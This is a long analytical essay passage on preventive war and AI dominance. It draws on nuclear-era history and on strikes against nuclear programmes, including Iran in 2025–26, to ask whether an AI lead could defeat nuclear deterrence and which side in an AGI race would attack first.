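In early 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven atomic bombs, none of them assembled. It held a monopoly on nuclear weapons during the years when it was least able to use them. On the department's figures, its stockpile grew from 170 bombs in the year the monopoly ended to 841 three years later.

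The war plans reflected this weakness. Gentile describes Pincher, a 1946 draft under which bombers would have attacked Soviet industry from Britain, Egypt and India while the United States mobilised for a possible invasion. The planners hoped the bombing would make the invasion unnecessary. Broiler, which the Joint Chiefs approved in November 1947, kept the air offensive but assumed fewer forces. In Crankshaft, a 1948 plan, officers considered attacking the Soviet population directly to break its will. They dropped the idea because they didn't understand how killing civilians would make the Soviets surrender. They also expected Soviet troops to overrun much of Western Europe, whatever the bombers did.

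In 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon examined what an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would achieve. The plan called for 133 bombs, far more than the 50 that the Department of Energy lists for 1948. The committee estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the public's will to fight and might even strengthen it. The historian David Holloway notes that the Joint Chiefs then approved an emergency war plan, Offtackle, on the assumption that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. Bombing also could not have made the American atomic monopoly permanent, because that would have required finding and controlling every Soviet laboratory and uranium mine.

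### Why Washington held back

Truman never adopted preventive war as policy. In 1950 General Anderson recommended it in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. That August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the administration disowned the speech. Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* quotes Truman calling preventive wars "weapons of dictators".

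The fullest official rejection of preventive war is in *NSC-68* (1950), a review of American strategy that a group led by Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote for Truman. The group thought American military strength was declining relative to Soviet strength. *Excerpts from NSC-68* includes its estimate that within four years a surprise Soviet attack could seriously damage vital centres in the United States. The group nonetheless rejected war, arguing that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet leadership surrender and that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. It also wrote that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that even a victory would do little to settle the ideological conflict. It would accept striking first only against an attack already under way or about to begin. It added that the United States was "not prepared" even to threaten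 to use its atomic superiority to force an agreement. It recommended rearming and changing the world situation "by means short of war".

Since military and moral reasons both pointed to restraint, we can't tell from the episode whether either would have been enough alone. Later events partly answer this. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), a study of American thinking about the nuclear balance from 1949 to 1954, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that officials worried constantly about losing their advantage and took preventive war much more seriously than historians had realised. He also linked their policy to the balance of forces. They were cautious early in the Korean War, when rearmament had barely begun, and readier to risk escalation by 1953, when they felt stronger.

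In a 1953 memorandum on the cost of endless deterrence, Eisenhower asked whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. By the end of 1954, his administration had formally rejected preventive war. It had a much bigger nuclear stockpile than Truman had in 1948, so a shortage of bombs can't fully explain US restraint. But Soviet forces had grown too, and Eisenhower's question suggests that moral objections had not put preventive war beyond discussion.

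The United States may also have held back from attacking the Soviet Union because it overestimated how long its nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. A government that expects four more years of monopoly can put off deciding whether to attack, and may not realize that its chance is ending until it has passed.

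Stalin might have had to submit to the United States while it alone had nuclear weapons, but he did not attack it. He ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945 and in the meantime kept an army that could threaten Western Europe. This is encouraging evidence about how a weaker state might respond, but Stalin had a realistic prospect of catching up and no good way to reach American laboratories. A rival that had no hope of catching up and had targets within reach would have more reason to attack.

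### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have often had to decide whether to let a particular enemy get the bomb. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons since 1941. Most took place during wars already under way. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. When Fuhrmann wrote, Israel had carried out the only two surprise raids in peacetime, on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor at al Kibar in 2007.

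Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, assembled a dataset of the occasions between 1941 and 2000 when states attacked nuclear programmes or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack when they felt highly threatened, particularly when the two states had fought before. The coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, a result that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.005). Another team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test how the cases were classified. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back.

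American deliberations over China seem to support the opposite conclusion. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his officials considered tactical nuclear strikes on Chinese facilities as well as sabotage by Taiwanese agents. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow sounded out Khrushchev about acting together, without success. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would change too little to justify the military risks and political damage of an attack. That September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected China to use plutonium, but the test showed that it had used enriched uranium, so a strike on the suspected plutonium plants might have missed the source of the bomb.

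In August 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in a border river, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear sites. China had a small nuclear arsenal by then. The threat alarmed China's leaders, who dispersed from Beijing in October and agreed to border talks. The Soviet Union did not attack. Its leaders may have intended to do so, or they may have wanted only to frighten China into negotiating, and the outcome fits both explanations.

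Israel's raid on Osirak is the standard example of a successful preventive attack. It destroyed the reactor and, by Fuhrmann's account, killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. It is much less clear whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. *Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, cites two prominent sceptics, Dan Reiter and Richard Betts. The sceptics argue that the reactor was badly suited to making weapons material while French technicians and international inspectors were watching it, and that the attack drove Saddam Hussein to pursue a larger, secret programme based on enriching uranium. In 1991 American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear plants because the United States didn't know they existed. Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Settling the argument would require knowing how quickly Iraq would have moved towards a bomb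 without the raid.

### The strikes on Iran

Fuhrmann had warned that Iran would be a harder target than Iraq or Syria because it had spread its programme over many sites. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined during the 12-day campaign. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was then known to be operating. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium on the day the bombing began. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stock's size or location.

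The campaign also disrupted the inspections that might have answered such questions. On 12 June Iran had told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency admits it still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

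Fighting resumed on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched a much larger war and killed Iran's supreme leader. American officials gave several reasons, including Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles and regime change. They also described the attack as preemptive, as the Bush administration had done with Iraq. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) records further strikes on nuclear facilities. Iran fired missiles at American allies and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, a form of retaliation that Fuhrmann had named years earlier. Its retaliation caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record.

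In June 2026 the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the agency expected to return. The ceasefire collapsed in July. By mid-November Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites, and in the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

Iran has not tested a bomb, so the strikes may have delayed one. But the attackers went to war again less than nine months after the first campaign, and inspectors now know less about the programme than they did before that campaign. This fits the objection that striking a capability often delays the problem without settling it. Iran's secrecy may also make another attack more likely, because its enemies can no longer rely on inspectors to rule out false suspicions.

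### What separated attack from restraint

Retaliation seems to matter more than Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics suggest. Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States did not attack China in 1964 or North Korea in 1994 partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. North Korea could have shelled Seoul, but William Perry, then defence secretary, later said that Washington had been "prepared to risk a war". An agreement removed the immediate need to decide whether to attack. The discrepancy may arise partly because the dataset includes attacks that governments only considered, and fear of retaliation may stop an attack without stopping officials from considering it. The programmes also belonged to states without nuclear weapons, so the statistics provide little evidence about the effect of fearing nuclear retaliation.

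| Potential attacker and target | Outcome | What the target could do in return |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, 1945–1950 | No attack | Overrun Western Europe |
| United States, China, 1963–1964 | No attack | Fight a large war in Asia |
| Soviet Union, China, 1969 | Threats only | Use a small nuclear arsenal and a very large army |
| Israel, Iraq, 1981 | Attack | Little, while at war with Iran |
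| United States, North Korea, 1994 | No attack | Shell Seoul |
| Israel, Syria, 2007 | Attack | Fire missiles, at the risk of a war it would lose |
| Israel and United States, Iran, 2025 | Attack | Fire missiles and disrupt oil shipping |

The table lists well-known cases, not a random sample, but the states that held back generally faced more dangerous opponents than those that attacked. Iran in 2025 is a partial exception. It had many ways to retaliate, but Israel and the United States accepted the risk and attacked.

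The Syrian reactor shows the effect of perceived threat unusually clearly, because two friendly governments made different choices about the same target. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning, and he declined. Israel, which bordered Syria and had fought it several times, bombed the reactor itself. Confidence of success can't explain the difference, since Bush had no doubt that his air force could destroy the reactor.

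The Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programs each depended on one main facility, so Israel could set them back by destroying it. American planners in the 1940s had no equivalent target, and those of 1964 misjudged how China was making its bomb. Deadlines also encourage attacks. Israel struck both reactors before they began operating, partly because bombing a working reactor can spread radioactive material. A government watching AI research would have no such obvious date, and might wait too long to decide or panic over a false sign.

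The target's form of government seems to matter too. Fuhrmann observes that every attack on a non-nuclear state's nuclear programme was against a non-democracy, even though democracies including Australia, Britain, France and India explored building the bomb or built it. He suggests that other states trust democracies more to use such weapons responsibly. Alliances could also explain much of this pattern, since Britain and France were allies of the United States, the country best able to stop them.

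Moral limits sometimes restrain attackers, but not reliably. Indian leaders approved and then cancelled a raid on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s, partly because they feared international condemnation. Silverstone examines the American debates over the Soviet Union and Iraq to ask whether democracies can start preventive wars at all. The United States showed that they can when it invaded Iraq in 2003. The strategist Colin Gray has defended preventive war as an option that the United States should use only very occasionally. Leaders who accept this view could persuade themselves that a threat of permanent domination was one of those occasions.

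### How permanent subordination differs

None of the states in these cases faced permanent subordination. When the United States lost its nuclear monopoly, it faced a dangerous equal, but not a state that could rule it. China's bomb didn't threaten American independence, and the Soviet Union after 1945 could expect to build its own bomb. In terms of the bargaining model, each state could count on a tolerable share of what was at stake after power shifted. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if it expected to lose almost everything permanently, and a forecast based on it would probably underestimate that government's reasons to fight.

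The record may also make states look less willing to attack than they are, because some leaders backed down early. A country that expects an attack may never start the programme that would provoke it, so the case never appears in a list of programmes that others attacked or tolerated.

Other features of the record exaggerate the danger. Almost every preventive strike on a nuclear programme hit a country without nuclear weapons. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but it was already losing a war and the missiles landed far from the reactor. The peacetime attackers were also usually stronger than their targets, whereas a rival trying to stop a singleton would be attacking a leader that was ahead of it. The record is therefore closer to the case of a leader attacking to stay ahead than to that of a desperate rival attacking to stop it. Burdette and Demelash likewise think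 a preventive war over AGI is more likely to begin as an attempt to preserve a monopoly than as an attempt to prevent one. The United States did not attack to preserve its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949, which is evidence against even that view, although its stockpile was too small for it to be sure of winning.

We can't tell from the historical cases how far these biases offset each other. The evidence for restraint is strongest where the target could do terrible damage in return and the potential attacker could accept the result of waiting. A bid for a singleton could make the result of waiting unacceptable while the target could still do that damage, and no government in the nuclear age has had to decide whether to attack under those conditions.

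## Whether a lead in AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A rival that could still destroy the leader's cities after falling behind in AI would have less reason to start a war while it is still strong. Much of the argument about war and singletons therefore depends on whether a second-strike capability could survive a large AI gap.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia. Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it cares about enough. As long as that remains true, AI could make a country far richer and stronger without letting it dominate other nuclear powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from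 a "strategic monopoly", which would also overturn the nuclear balance. A leader with only subnuclear dominance might subdue most of the world, since most countries have no nuclear weapons, but it could not safely invade the few that do.

### The case that a lead would be enough

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI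 systems were rapidly improving themselves.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison shows only what might happen in a conventional war. Aschenbrenner goes further and claims that the advantage would probably be enough to destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent before it could be used. He argues that better sensors and analysis would find the submarines and mobile launchers that now survive by hiding, and that automated factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Superhuman hacking and swarms of tiny drones might disable forces from within, and a superintelligence might also invent weapons nobody has thought of yet. As evidence for missile defence, he cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which defenders stopped 99% of some 300 missiles. But the remaining 1%, about three missiles, could have destroyed three cities if they had carried nuclear warheads.

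In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes a similar case without assuming superintelligence. He argues that the expense of defeating nuclear arsenals has protected them. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. An AI lead could reverse this by automating the design, engineering and paperwork that make military equipment so expensive. If automation cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the advantage would shift to the side building defences.

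Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut costs tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his illustrative figures, that would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold saving. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale expects savings there too, because much of the price of a specialised component pays for testing and engineering.

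### How sure an attacker would have to be

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worth attempting. Let $V$ be the value of victory to the attacker, $D$ the damage it would suffer from retaliation, $I$ the cost of the strike itself and $\pi$ the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If the attacker loses nothing by waiting, it breaks even when

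$$V = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Suppose $D$ is 100 and $I$ is 1. With a 50% chance of success, victory must be worth 102, slightly more than the damage from retaliation. With a 90% chance the figure falls to about 12, and with a 99% chance to about 2. A leader that valued supremacy highly enough might therefore attack without being certain of success.

But even 90% is hard to reach, because the strike has to succeed against every target. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines has only a 60% chance of destroying them all, if the chances are independent. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so if one escaped and missile defences stopped 95% of what it fired, ten warheads would still arrive. A state trying to form a singleton would also face several nuclear powers. If it had a 90% chance of disarming each of three, its chance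 of disarming all three would be about 73%, again assuming independence.

The formula treats waiting as neutral, but waiting may help or hurt the leader. A leader needs a stronger reason to gamble if it expects its lead to keep growing, and a weaker one if it expects to be attacked. The paper argues that the threat of retaliation would not restrain anyone in a race for AGI, because the winner would dominate in every domain. This assumes that a lead in AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, which is the question in dispute.

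### Fearon's reply

James Fearon makes the fullest case that nuclear deterrence would survive advances in AI. *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025) argues that even a superintelligence is unlikely to let anyone disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Fearon asks what a superintelligence could not do, and objects to debates in which one side may credit AI with any ability that physics allows. On that assumption, every defence fails, and racing to build the technology makes no sense either, because no government, including one's own, would be safe to trust with it.

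An AI could not break the laws of physics, and Fearon doubts that a leakproof missile shield is compatible with physics and engineering. It also could not predict a random choice. If a general tosses a coin in private to choose between two lines of attack, an AI could not know the result before the order goes out, however intelligent it was, because the information is unavailable. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that armies learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on the Allies misreading where the main attack would come. If they had realised sooner, they might have cut off the advancing army, so even the best plan an AI could have found would still have been a gamble.

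A captain can make a submarine's course unpredictable by choosing it at random, but a good enough sensor might still detect the submarine. Fearon's case against a disarming strike therefore rests more on complexity. Thousands of sensors, weapons, programs and people would all have to work as intended, at nearly the same moment, against an enemy trying to make them fail. Nobody could rehearse this realistically, and because the strike happens only once, engineers couldn't improve it through daily use as they can an air traffic system. An AI could simulate the attack, but its owners would have no good way to tell whether the simulation was right. AI's discoveries in mathematics are different because mathematicians can check a proof before they rely on it. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty would accept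 it without question.

Fearon also expects a delay between having an idea and putting it to use. A design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production methods, training and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Meanwhile, the target can disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, build decoys and add new weapons. He suggests protecting radio orders with both strong encryption and printed tables of random codes, which would still work if an AI found a weakness in the encryption.

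Even a perfect missile shield would not end the nuclear threat, because a state could use undersea weapons or hide devices near their targets in advance. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders or officers, though he suspects there would then be bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

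He uses North Korea to show how little ordinary superiority counts against a nuclear power. It has 7% of the population of the United States, 2% of China's and a tiny economy, yet neither country could safely invade it, and American pressure has not stopped it building more weapons. Nuclear weapons may not be the only reason, however, since the threat to Seoul was already a concern for Washington in 1994, before North Korea had them. The example also shows only that today's kind of superiority fails, whereas Aschenbrenner predicts a much larger gap.

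War between nuclear powers is still possible. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear confrontation to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome often wins. A state fighting for its survival should be willing to accept more risk than a leader that only wants supremacy, which makes it harder to form a singleton by force. But a long auction can end in nuclear war, so a leader that kept pressing might cause one without ever deciding to start it.

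Weisiger adds that disarming a country is easier than ruling it. The United States had far more military power than it needed to defeat the governments of Iraq and Afghanistan, but it still could not establish the political order it wanted. The advanced AI in Aschenbrenner's scenario might make occupation easier through robotic police and constant surveillance, so the difficulty of ruling a conquered country looks like a less durable obstacle than nuclear retaliation.

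### Hiding and finding

Fearon's discussion of the search for hidden weapons draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book about AI and nuclear war. An attacker would need to perform sensor fusion, which means combining many faint, noisy readings from different instruments into one picture of where everything is. According to Fearon, Geist argues that this problem is computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish it, possibly not even a quantum one. Defenders can make the problem as hard as they like by adding decoys.

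Results about intractability usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and computers often find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly. But this only partly helps an attacker who must find every submarine, because an approximate answer is of little use and the defender will try to create the hardest case.

Winter-Levy gives practical reasons why missile submarines would be hard to find, even with AI. A searcher must cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks most of the signals that work in air, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. He accepts that AI could help by filtering noise and combining data, but says states could jam the sensors, feed them false signals and guard the waters where their own submarines patrol. He cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain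 reliable second-strike forces for at least the next 20 years.

The Cold War record contains evidence for both sides. For parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* reports that a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, a new type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. So a second-strike capability that looks secure can become vulnerable for a time. Yet the United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union had time to adapt.

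The assumption most likely to fail is that defenders would have time to adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case depends on every improvement in finding weapons being matched by an improvement in hiding them, and Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff in AI could change the answer. Pimpale grants that keeping some ability to retaliate is generally much easier than building a defence against it, but he thinks an attacker with better AI could respond to each countermeasure faster than the defender could produce the next.

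### Methods nobody has imagined

Fearon's countermeasures address only methods that people have thought of, and a superintelligence might find others. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. A gorilla could consider every way of fighting it knew and still not think of a rifle. Rendall and colleagues also quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who wrote in 2024 that a superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God".

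This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that deterrence will survive, but a poor reason to predict that it will fail, since people who cannot imagine the attack cannot estimate its chance of success either. The comparison also weakens some parts of Fearon's argument more than others. A superintelligence might overturn his claims about what defenders could do, because they rest on present knowledge. His claim about coin tosses does not rest on present knowledge, because better reasoning cannot supply information that the reasoner has no way to obtain. His points about factories and field tests fall somewhere in between, since a superintelligence could design a faster factory, but somebody or something would still have to build it.

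### Weakening deterrence without defeating it

An AI lead could be dangerous even if Fearon is right. Lieutenant General John Shanahan warns, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, that AI that can reliably find submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the mere impression that an enemy can locate a state's weapons might be enough to undermine deterrence. The next section covers what leaders are likely to believe, but some of the danger would come from sensible precautions.

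A state that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack can build more of them, keep them on higher alert or plan to launch as soon as its sensors show incoming missiles. Launching on warning makes the weapons harder to destroy on the ground, but a false alarm could then start a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Each of these steps helps to preserve the state's ability to retaliate but leaves less time to correct a mistake.

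A partial improvement could also rule out peace in Fearon's older model, where peace requires the two sides' combined costs of war to exceed the advantage of striking first. In the earlier example, the costs came to 0.4 and the advantage to 0.3. Suppose better missile defences cut the leader's cost from 0.2 to 0.05. The combined cost falls to 0.25, so peace can no longer hold, even though striking first is no more likely to succeed. The leader's cost would start much higher against a large nuclear arsenal, so peace could still hold after a modest improvement.

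Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to launch a planned attack merely because its chances have improved. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. He proposes making second-strike forces more robust, which he believes is possible, though he accepts that the resulting arms race would have its own dangers. Pimpale similarly expects shorter decision times and larger arsenals well before anyone could carry out a disarming strike.

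### The estimates and what could change them

| Source | Could an AI lead defeat nuclear deterrence? |
|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Likely with a lead of a couple of years; a few months might be enough |
| Delaney | Over 50% for a decisive advantage, by any route, if one country alone develops superintelligence |
| Pimpale | Possible 2 to 5 years after a country gains a sufficient lead |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | Very difficult, with a fast takeoff the main exception |
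| A reader replying to Delaney | Under 10% for a decisive advantage |
| Fearon | Unlikely |
| Weisiger | Almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting it |

These are informed guesses, and they don't all answer the same question. Delaney's figure includes outgrowing the rest of the world and inventing new weapons, as well as undermining retaliation. His critic thought that a second strike would be difficult to prevent, that drone swarms might meet effective defences, and that AI would struggle to surpass the best human hackers.

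The doubt about hacking looks weaker in 2026. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a demonstration that AI can find software vulnerabilities, which an attacker might use to confuse or delay an enemy's warning systems. But he still thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack those systems outright, and Weisiger sees no reliable way for an AI to reach systems physically disconnected from outside networks.

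AI may also be improving faster than some of these forecasts assumed. Pimpale expected systems of the early 2030s to complete tasks lasting several days. The leading models already succeed about half the time at some software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. If that progress continues, AI may automate weapons design before the mid-2030s, when he expected it. But faster design would speed up construction and testing much less. If AI did 80% of the work on a 20-year weapons programme instantly, and the rest took as long as before, the programme would still take four years.

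The length of the lead may matter more than how capable AI becomes. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, far less than the two to five years he thinks a leader would need to turn an advantage in AI into a disarming capability. On those figures, China would match the AI the United States started with long before the United States had finished building that capability. Espionage could shorten the lead further. This would change if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a seven-month lead meant far better technology, or if robots built the necessary equipment in months.

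Fearon's side should become less confident if navies could keep track of alerted, well-defended submarines through long exercises, if interceptors became cheaper than the missiles and decoys they had to stop, or if AI-designed weapons went from idea to mass production within a year. Aschenbrenner's side should become less confident if cheap decoys kept defeating better sensors, if weapons programmes stayed slow after AI had taken over the design work, or if laggards kept catching up within months. Some of this evidence will stay secret. A leader that found a way to disarm its rivals would have a reason to hide it, because revealing it would give them time to respond. But hiding it would remove the chance of winning without a war, because, as Pimpale observes, a rival might surrender if it knew that it could no longer retaliate.

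## Who would attack first in a race for AI dominance

Burdette and Demelash, writing for the American research organisation RAND in May 2025, thought a war over AI dominance was unlikely, but more likely to be started by a state defending a monopoly on AGI than by the side that is losing the race. The losing side may seem the more likely attacker because it has the most to fear from waiting, and the bargaining model gives it a reason to strike while it still can.

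Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from the final version of the report. A state considering a preventive attack would ask how power is likely to shift, how well each kind of attack would work, how much it would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger, even if it never invades. In the bargaining model, an expected shift in power toward the rival and the fear of later conflict make waiting look worse, while an effective attack with small losses makes fighting look better.

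Burdette and Demelash used these variables to analyse three scenarios for preventive action. They found the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first. According to Clark's summary of the argument, a country that is behind may feel it has time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies.

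Leaders would launch a desperate attack only if they believed that the shift in power would be decisive and irreversible, that it would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, that force could prevent it, and that using force wouldn't start a general war that destroyed them anyway. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders who believed all this "might roll the iron dice". If an adviser gave each belief a 50% chance of being right, assuming the ones before it were right, the chance that all four were right would be about 6%. On that estimate, attacking looks like a poor bet, but even a small chance of war is alarming if the war could be nuclear.

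### Why the leader might strike

A country can be ahead and still expect to decline, as Germany did in 1914. A state with a monopoly on AGI would be in a similar position if it expected others to copy the technology within a year or two. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, writes in *Averting Attacks Against AGI Development* (2025) that preventive attack could appeal to a state determined to keep the advantage AGI had given it.

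A simple calculation shows how the leader could have more reason to attack than the rival. Let $G$ be the loss a state fears if it waits, $r$ the chance that the danger is real, $s$ the chance that an attack would remove it, and $c$ the cost of the war. If a failed attack changes nothing except by costing $c$, attacking pays when

$$s \times r \times G > c$$

The figures below are invented, and they measure everything as a share of the total prize, as in the earlier examples.

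| Potential attacker | Loss it fears ($G$) | Chance the danger is real ($r$) | Chance the attack works ($s$) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival that would lose its half | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Leader that would drop from everything to half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Rival that expects destruction | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Leader that would keep 80% anyway | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.14 |

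If war costs each side 0.2, a leader that would drop to half attacks, but a rival that would lose its half does not, although both fear the same loss. The leader attacks because it has seen what AGI can do, while the rival is still guessing, and because it is stronger, so its attack is more likely to work. The rival attacks and the leader does not if the rival expects destruction and the leader would keep most of its gains even after others caught up. If the threat of retaliation raised the cost of war to 0.4, neither side would attack in either case. The leader can therefore have the stronger motive to attack while war remains unlikely, so Burdette and Demelash's two findings are compatible.

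Who attacks first depends largely on whether the lead is growing or shrinking. A leader whose AI is improving faster than anyone else's has little to gain from a war, since it only has to wait while its rival declines. The claim that expecting a lasting first-mover advantage makes attacks more likely therefore fits a frightened rival better than a leader, because a leader sure that its advantage will last has no need to fight for it. The claim fits a leader only if the leader thinks that keeping its advantage depends on stopping everyone else now.

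Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster* (2025) that the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state hackers. If he is right, a rival has less need to bomb the leader's data centres because it can steal from them, and bombing them would destroy what its spies could have copied. The leader, however, has more reason to fear that its monopoly is about to end. It would presumably try better security and tighter export controls before attacking, since both are much cheaper than a war.

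### What the trailing side could do instead

China, which currently trails the United States, may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders might choose to be fast followers, letting American companies do the expensive pioneering and expecting China to make better use of the results. Espionage would then be a priority, and an attack would be counterproductive. China's leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

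A conventional attack on American AI would also be very difficult. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mueller likewise thinks the size and diversity of the American industry already make it hard to attack effectively. China's industry is under more central control, which might make it easier to disrupt, although its computers aren't necessarily all in one place.

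Smaller attacks are harder to rule out. Mueller's definition of preventive attack covers cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and psychological warfare as well as missiles, and the targets could be chip factories, power lines, the AI models themselves or the people who build them. Some of these attacks require so few resources that even a tiny chance of success can make them worthwhile, so a defender that makes success unlikely may still fail to deter them. An attacker that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. And a state losing the race might accept retaliation against its own AI industry if its attack would do more damage to its rival's.

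*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the revised version of Burdette and Demelash's report, leaves room for attacks short of war. The working paper's abstract compared the likelihood of preventive wars, while the revised abstract says that preventive "attacks" are more likely to be attempts to preserve a monopoly. Both abstracts describe the probability of war as low. A hidden attack on a few power stations would be much easier to order than a war, so a trailing state might well commit the first hostile act even if the leading state is more likely to start a war. Mueller warns that small wars can grow out of even smaller incidents, and big wars out of small ones.

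War might also start for reasons unrelated to who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that its disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China. They expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in fighting. Mueller adds that in a war over Taiwan, either country might attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken it.

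### What leaders believe

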